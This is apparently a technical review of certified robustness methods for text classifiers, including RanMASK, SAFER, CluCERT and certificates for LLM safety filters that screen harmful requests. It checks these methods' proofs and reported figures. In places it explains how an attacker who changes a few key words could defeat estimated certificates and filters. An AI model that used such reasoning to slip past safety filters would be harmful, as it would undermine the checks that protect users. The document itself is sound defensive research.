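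The paper's headline gain of 64% over SAFER is weak evidence about synonyms, because it averages over five attacks and counts SAFER's certified accuracy as zero for the four that insert, delete or reorder words. Under TextFooler, the only substitution attack of the five, the averages are 88.0% for Text-CRS and 86.5% for SAFER. The attacked texts were also prepared against ordinary models, not against the defenses.

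### Regions built from whole rewordings

A defender can generate rewordings of a whole sentence, rather than list substitutes for each word, and prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout a region around them. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use a sentence encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. Their region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings, after they rotate the space to make the box fit more tightly. The rewordings can differ in length because every sentence's vector has the same number of entries.

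The proof covers every point in the box, but most points correspond to no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between a region and the sentences it represents. They therefore report how many generated rewordings fall inside the regions as well as how many regions they can verify.

Their classifiers are small networks with two layers that sit on top of the encoder. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. For comparison, they also drew cubes of a fixed size around each sentence. ERAN and Marabou are two verification programs, and Marabou is the more precise:

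| Questions | Region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cube, ±0.005 | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| Robot | Cube, ±0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot | Box around rewordings | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical | Cube, ±0.005 | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |
| Medical | Cube, ±0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Box around rewordings | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

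The smallest cubes have the highest verified share but contain almost no rewordings, so the verified share alone is a misleading measure. The boxes around rewordings have a higher verified share than the larger cubes and contain more rewordings, although for the robot questions the two have about the same average volume. Placing a region where real sentences lie therefore helps both verification and coverage.

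The last column counts rewordings inside any region, verified or not. If the verified boxes held their proportional share, about 6% of the robot rewordings and 18% of the medical ones would fall inside them. The true shares could be higher or lower because boxes overlap and differ in size.

The rewordings of the robot questions are typing errors and simple changes such as dropped words, altered word order and different verb tenses. They include no synonyms, so the 47.7% isn't evidence about contextual substitutes. The medical set is more relevant because it also includes sentences rewritten by a language model.

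Generated rewordings can also change a sentence's meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the listener is human. If the vector of that sentence falls inside a verified region for robot questions, the classifier is certain to mislabel it.

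## Can a text model be certified without a synonym list?

A defender can certify a text model without a synonym list by limiting how many words an attacker may change, rather than which words the attacker may use. The resulting word-count certificate covers any replacement of up to d words, whether the new words are synonyms, misspellings or a language model's suggestions for that sentence.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents RanMASK, a method that several later ones build on. RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random, and classifies each copy from the words that remain. Like SAFER, it then takes the most frequent label. Zeng and colleagues train the classifier, a RoBERTa model, on texts with the same share of hidden words so that it learns to classify incomplete texts. They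 use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to compute the certificate, and accept a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a text.

### Copies that hide every changed word

Take a news item of 44 words, about the average length in AG News. At the setting that Zeng and colleagues prefer for this collection, RanMASK hides 90% of the words, which leaves four. Suppose an attacker changes five words. A copy that hides all five looks the same whether it comes from the original item or the altered one, so the classifier gives it the same label. The probability that the four visible words avoid all five changed positions is

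39/44 · 38/43 · 37/42 · 36/41 = 0.606.

The other 39.4% of copies show at least one changed word. For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, this share is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

Let p be the share of copies of the original text that receive the right label, and p′ the same share for the altered text. As in SAFER's proof, the copies that the attack doesn't affect contribute equally to both, and in the worst case all the others switch to a wrong label. The share can therefore fall by at most

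p − p′ ≤ β · Δ,

where β is the share of right labels among those copies of the original that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change. If p − βΔ is above 0.5, the right label keeps its majority. The new words appear nowhere in this argument, so the defender needs no synonym list.

The argument requires RanMASK to choose which positions to hide without regard to the words. In some of their attack tests, Zeng and colleagues instead hid a word more often if BERT gave it a low probability. Changing a word then changes which positions RanMASK tends to hide, so the theorem no longer applies.

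Since β is a share, it can't exceed 1, and setting it to 1 is always safe. Zeng and colleagues instead set it equal to the vote share p, which makes the condition easier to meet. For the 44-word item with four visible words, these are the vote shares that a certificate requires:

| Changed words | Δ | Vote share needed with β = 1 | Vote share needed with β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.591 | 0.550 |
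| 2 | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.754 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 0.327 | 0.827 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.894 | 0.825 |
| 6 | 0.456 | 0.956 | 0.920 |
| 7 | 0.513 | impossible | impossible |

These figures treat p as known. Estimating it from 5,000 copies raises the requirement for five words slightly, to about 0.90 with β = 1 and 0.84 with β = p.

If RanMASK hides 90% of the words in a text, it can't certify the text against seven changed words, because more than half of the masked copies would show at least one of them. A longer text doesn't help much. Even in a long review, the share of copies that hide all d changed words is about 0.9ᵈ, which drops below one half at d = 7. BERT-Attack changed about seven words in an average AG News item and nine in an average IMDB review. SAFER's certificates allow changes to every word in a text, but only to listed synonyms.

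### An average in place of the worst case

The value of β depends on which positions the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by averaging over random sets of positions. The average was so close to the vote share that they used the vote share instead.

This agreement would occur with any classifier, so it isn't evidence that the estimate is safe. Every copy of the 44-word item shows four words, and a random set of five positions includes at least one of them with probability 0.394, whichever four they are. Averaging over random sets therefore gives every copy equal weight, so the average of β is exactly the ordinary vote share.

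An attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose five words carry the topic of the item. The classifier is right on every copy that shows at least one of them and on 72% of the copies that show none. The vote share is then

0.394 + 0.606 · 0.72 = 0.830.

With β = 0.830, the formula guarantees that at least 0.503 of the copies keep the right label, so the item gets a certificate for any five words. Suppose an attacker replaces the five topic words with words from another topic, and every copy that shows one of them switches to that topic. The right label then keeps only 0.606 · 0.72 = 0.436 of the votes and can lose. For these five positions, β was 1, not 0.830. Attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack start by looking for such words.

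In the journal version, published under the same title, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) defend the estimate by stating that β is "far less than 1 by its definition", but the definition only makes β a probability, which can be as high as 1. They also observe that altered texts are fragile and that hiding some of the replaced words often restores the right label. That may be true of texts that current attacks produce, but a certificate has to hold for every text in the certified set.

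For short texts, a defender could avoid the estimate, though Zeng and colleagues didn't do this. A 44-word item has about 1.09 million sets of five positions. For each set, the defender can count how many of the 5,000 copies both hide all five positions and receive the right label. If the smallest of these counts is a clear majority, the certificate is valid. A margin of about 0.04 would keep the risk of error below 5% across all the sets, and the classifier would not have to run again.

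### How many words RanMASK certifies

Zeng and colleagues report that they can certify over half of the AG News texts against any change of five words, and over half of the SST-2 sentences against any change of two. They tested 1,000 texts from each collection. "Words certified" is the number they report for at least half of the texts, counting misclassified texts as failures:

| Share of words hidden | AG News, accuracy | AG News, words certified | SST-2, accuracy | SST-2, words certified |
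|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

The classifier still labels 91.1% of news items correctly when nine in ten words are masked. On SST-2, masking that many words reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, because a sentence's sentiment often depends on one or two words.

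However, some of the certified numbers can't be right. If RanMASK hides 40% of the words, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies. Even if every copy of the original had the right label, the theorem would guarantee only 40% of the votes after one change. So no text can be certified against one changed word, yet the table gives one word for both collections. When RanMASK hides 70% of the words, two changed words are both hidden in slightly less than half of the copies, so a certificate for two words is almost never possible.

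One possible explanation is in the printed algorithm, which starts at d = 0, adds 1 whenever the condition holds, and returns d when the condition fails. It therefore returns the smallest number of words it could not certify. If the experiments used this procedure, every count in the table is one too high, and the headline results drop to any four words on AG News and any one word on SST-2.

The proven number is lower still because β is estimated. For a 44-word item, certifying four words with β = p requires a vote share of 0.743. With β = 1, the same share certifies only two words. The experiments therefore probably prove robustness to between two and four changed words for over half of the AG News items, depending on how far their vote shares exceed the minimum.

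When Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK's accuracy under attack, they hid only 30% of the words on SST-2 and IMDB, and only 15% on SNLI. By the same arithmetic, the theorem can't certify even one changed word at those rates, so the accuracy reported on these three datasets is that of an uncertified defense.

### Certificates for safety filters

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, prove a bound for masking that avoids the estimate. They hide each token (a word or part of a word) independently with some probability m. All d changed tokens are hidden with probability mᵈ, so

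p′ ≥ p − (1 − mᵈ).

This is the safe form with β = 1. For m = 0.9 and five changes, the vote share can fall by 0.41, close to RanMASK's 0.394.

They also prove that no better bound is possible from the vote share alone. The proof constructs a classifier that has the same vote share and reaches the bound. This classifier assigns its correct labels first to copies that show a changed position, and it mislabels all of those copies after the attack, much like the classifier in the five-topic-word example. RanMASK's estimate uses no information about the classifier except its vote share, so it can't be valid in general.

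Chen and colleagues apply the bound to filters that screen requests to a chatbot. A language model classifies many randomly altered copies of a request, and the filter flags the request if enough copies are classified as harmful. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, a filter that used GPT-4o and altered the copies by hiding tokens was certified against an average of 2.00 changed tokens. The average was 1.82 with Llama-3-8B and 1.00 with Vicuna-7B. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gave similar results.

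These filters hide only 10% of the tokens, too few for any certificate under a majority vote. They can still be certified because they flag a request if more than 0.0046% of the copies look harmful. Even if all copies of the original look harmful, the bound guarantees only that at least a fraction 0.1ᵈ of the copies will still look harmful after d changes. That is 0.01% for four changes and 0.001% for five, so the certificate can never exceed four tokens. Raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduces the average certificate to zero.

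Such a low threshold makes sense for a filter that only has to guarantee its "harmful" verdicts. But it gives no protection against false alarms, and with fewer than about 21,700 copies, the filter has to flag a request if even one copy looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless requests from another collection, and they caution that this check does not independently measure the false alarm rate. Each certificate also took a million copies. With 10,000, the average for masking over six configurations fell from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

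### Filling in the hidden words

RanMASK needs a classifier trained on texts full of gaps. A company that uses someone else's language model usually can't retrain it, and the model may perform poorly on a text missing most of its words. Several methods therefore fill the gaps before classifying. In SelfDenoise, Ji and colleagues (2024) have a large language model fill them. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) use a version of BERT that they trained further on texts from the same collection.

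The proof still works as long as the filler is given only the masked text. Gietz and Kalita assume a deterministic filler, which turns two identical masked copies into identical texts. A random filler would also work, because it would produce each possible text with the same probability from either copy.

Filling in the hidden words did not increase the number of certified words in Gietz and Kalita's tests of MaskPure. On AG News, they report certificates for two words when 60% or 70% of the text is hidden, with accuracies of 94.0% and 93.1%. RanMASK's reported number is also two at both settings, with slightly higher accuracy, though it used RoBERTa instead of BERT. MaskPure reuses the estimate β = p and appears to share the counting problem, since the paper reports a certificate for one word with only 10% of the text hidden, although 90% of the copies would show that word.

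CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, replaces hidden words with substitutes from WordNet, neighbours in a vector space and specialised word lists, instead of asking a model to fill the gaps. Generating 1,000 copies of a text this way takes about a seventh of the time it takes with a large language model. But looking up a synonym requires the original word, so the filling step has to be given the word that was hidden. In one of their examples, "flights" becomes "travel" or "departures", and "concern" becomes "care".

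CluCERT replaces a hidden word with a substitute that depends on that word, so copies of the original and altered texts can differ even when the changed word is hidden. Suppose a review has ten words, CluCERT leaves three in place, and an attacker changes "good" to "bad". The formula allows the vote share to fall by at most 0.3, the probability that the changed word stays in place. But CluCERT may replace "good" with "fine" and "bad" with "poor". Every copy of the original review then contains "good" or "fine", and every copy of the altered one contains "bad" or "poor", so the vote share for "positive" can fall from 1 to 0.

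The appendix to CluCERT assumes that these copies are identical. Its proof concludes that when all the changed words are hidden, the filled texts agree because the visible words do. This step assumes that the filler is deterministic once the hidden positions are known. That isn't enough, because a fixed lookup table is deterministic and still returns different synonyms for "good" and "bad". The step would be valid under the paper's formal definition of the filler, which takes only the masked text as input, but that definition doesn't match the method described in the rest of the paper.

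A valid bound for this method would have to compare the substitutes for the original word with those for the attacker's word. SAFER makes this comparison using the overlap of its replacement sets, which requires a synonym list.

CluCERT also includes two steps that the theorem doesn't cover. Before CluCERT hides any words, a language model ranks the words in the text by importance and discards the less important ones. The certificate then counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the original could alter the ranking and so change several words of the shortened text at once.

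After filling, CluCERT groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. Wang and colleagues prove that this filtering increases the number of certified words if it raises the leading label's share of the votes and lowers the other labels' shares. But they assume that the original bound still applies to the filtered votes. An attack could change which group is largest, so that the votes come from different copies.

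The theorem has a factor γ in place of β. The appendix defines γ as the highest probability, over all texts and all choices of hidden positions, that an attack changes the label of a copy that shows a changed word. If the classifier and the filler are deterministic, γ is 1 as soon as one change to a text changes the label of one copy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless set γ equal to the vote share, citing the earlier work and an assumption of independence.

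The following averages, measured with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, should be read with these problems in mind. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 words | 2.78 words | 0.80 words |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 words | 3.08 words | 0.92 words |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 words | 3.38 words | 1.05 words |
| CluCERT | 1.58 words | 3.51 words | 1.16 words |

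CluCERT's advantage over RanMASK may come from the same feature that invalidates the proof. A substitute for a hidden word reveals much about that word, so the classifier's votes are more accurate and the vote share rises. The formula, which assumes the classifier has no information about the hidden words, then converts the higher share into more certified words.

### Changing text and images together

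Some models read text and images together, for example to detect hateful memes whose caption and picture are each harmless alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate against an attacker who changes up to d tokens and also changes the image by a limited amount. The defense alters the tokens at random, as the methods above do, and adds random noise to the image.

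Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee safety against an attacker who changes both. Suppose the defense hides each token with probability 0.9 and 90% of the altered copies receive the right label. At least 63% of the copies keep that label after any change of three tokens, and at least 61% do after an image shift as large as the standard deviation of the noise. Either change alone is therefore safe under a majority vote. If the attacker makes both, the formula for joint changes guarantees only 39%, which is less than a majority.

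For text alone, the method reduces to the kind of bound Chen and colleagues use, so it certifies no additional words. But a classifier that also takes images as input needs the joint calculation, because a word-count certificate computed for a fixed image can fail if an attacker also changes the image.

### When one word decides the label

A word-count certificate treats all replacements alike. If it covers changing "terrible" to "horrible", it also covers changing "terrible" to "wonderful". It therefore covers substitutes that a fixed synonym list omits, but it also guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer when the replacements reverse the text's meaning.

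The journal version of RanMASK restricts its theorem to altered texts close enough in meaning to keep the right label. This doesn't change the certificate, because the condition p − βΔ > 0.5 contains no measure of meaning. When the condition holds, it guarantees the same label for any replacement of up to d words, whether or not the replacement preserves the meaning.

For some texts, this rules out a useful certificate. "A good film" and "a bad film" differ in one word and have opposite labels, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a certificate for d = 1 at either.

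With RanMASK, the conflict arises in choosing how many words to hide. To certify a prediction against one changed word, the method must hide each word in more than half of the copies. But then "good" and "bad" are hidden in most copies of the two reviews, which makes those copies identical. Whatever label the classifier gives to most of them will be wrong for one of the reviews. Zeng and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a sentence whose only positive word is "love". A classifier can reliably recognise the sentence as positive only if that word is visible in more than half of the copies.

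If more words have to change before the label does, there is more room. Suppose two texts of equal length have different correct labels and differ in n words. If the classifier labels both correctly and has certificates for r₁ words at one and r₂ at the other, then

r₁ + r₂ < n.

Otherwise, the two certified sets would share a text, and both original texts would have to receive the same label. A news item usually has several words that point to its topic, so n is often larger for news than for one-sentence film reviews. This fits the higher certified numbers on AG News.

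Chen and colleagues estimated this limit for their harmful requests. They define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before a request stops being harmful. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2. A filter that always classifies requests correctly can be certified for at most K − 1 tokens. By their annotation, K − 1 averages 2.12 on the 50 requests, so the GPT-4o filter's average of 2.00 leaves almost no room for improvement. A certificate can exceed K − 1 for a particular request only if the filter would still flag the request after it had become harmless.

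Repeating the information in a request raises the limit, K − 1, more than it raises the certificates. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 on average, but the Llama-3-8B filter's average certificate rose only from 1.82 to 3.88 tokens. That is close to the maximum of four when 10% of the tokens are hidden. Hiding 25% raised the average certificate to 6.84 tokens, where the maximum is seven.

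Mathematics problems allow the least freedom to replace words, because changing a single number usually changes the answer. If Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more, he has 5, and if he buys 4 more, he has 7. Wang and colleagues define their certificates to cover every replacement, "regardless of how the perturbations are constructed". On GSM8K the certificates cover an average of 1.16 replaced words, so some problems have certificates for at least two. If such a certificate were valid for the problem about Tom, the model would have to answer 5 in both cases.
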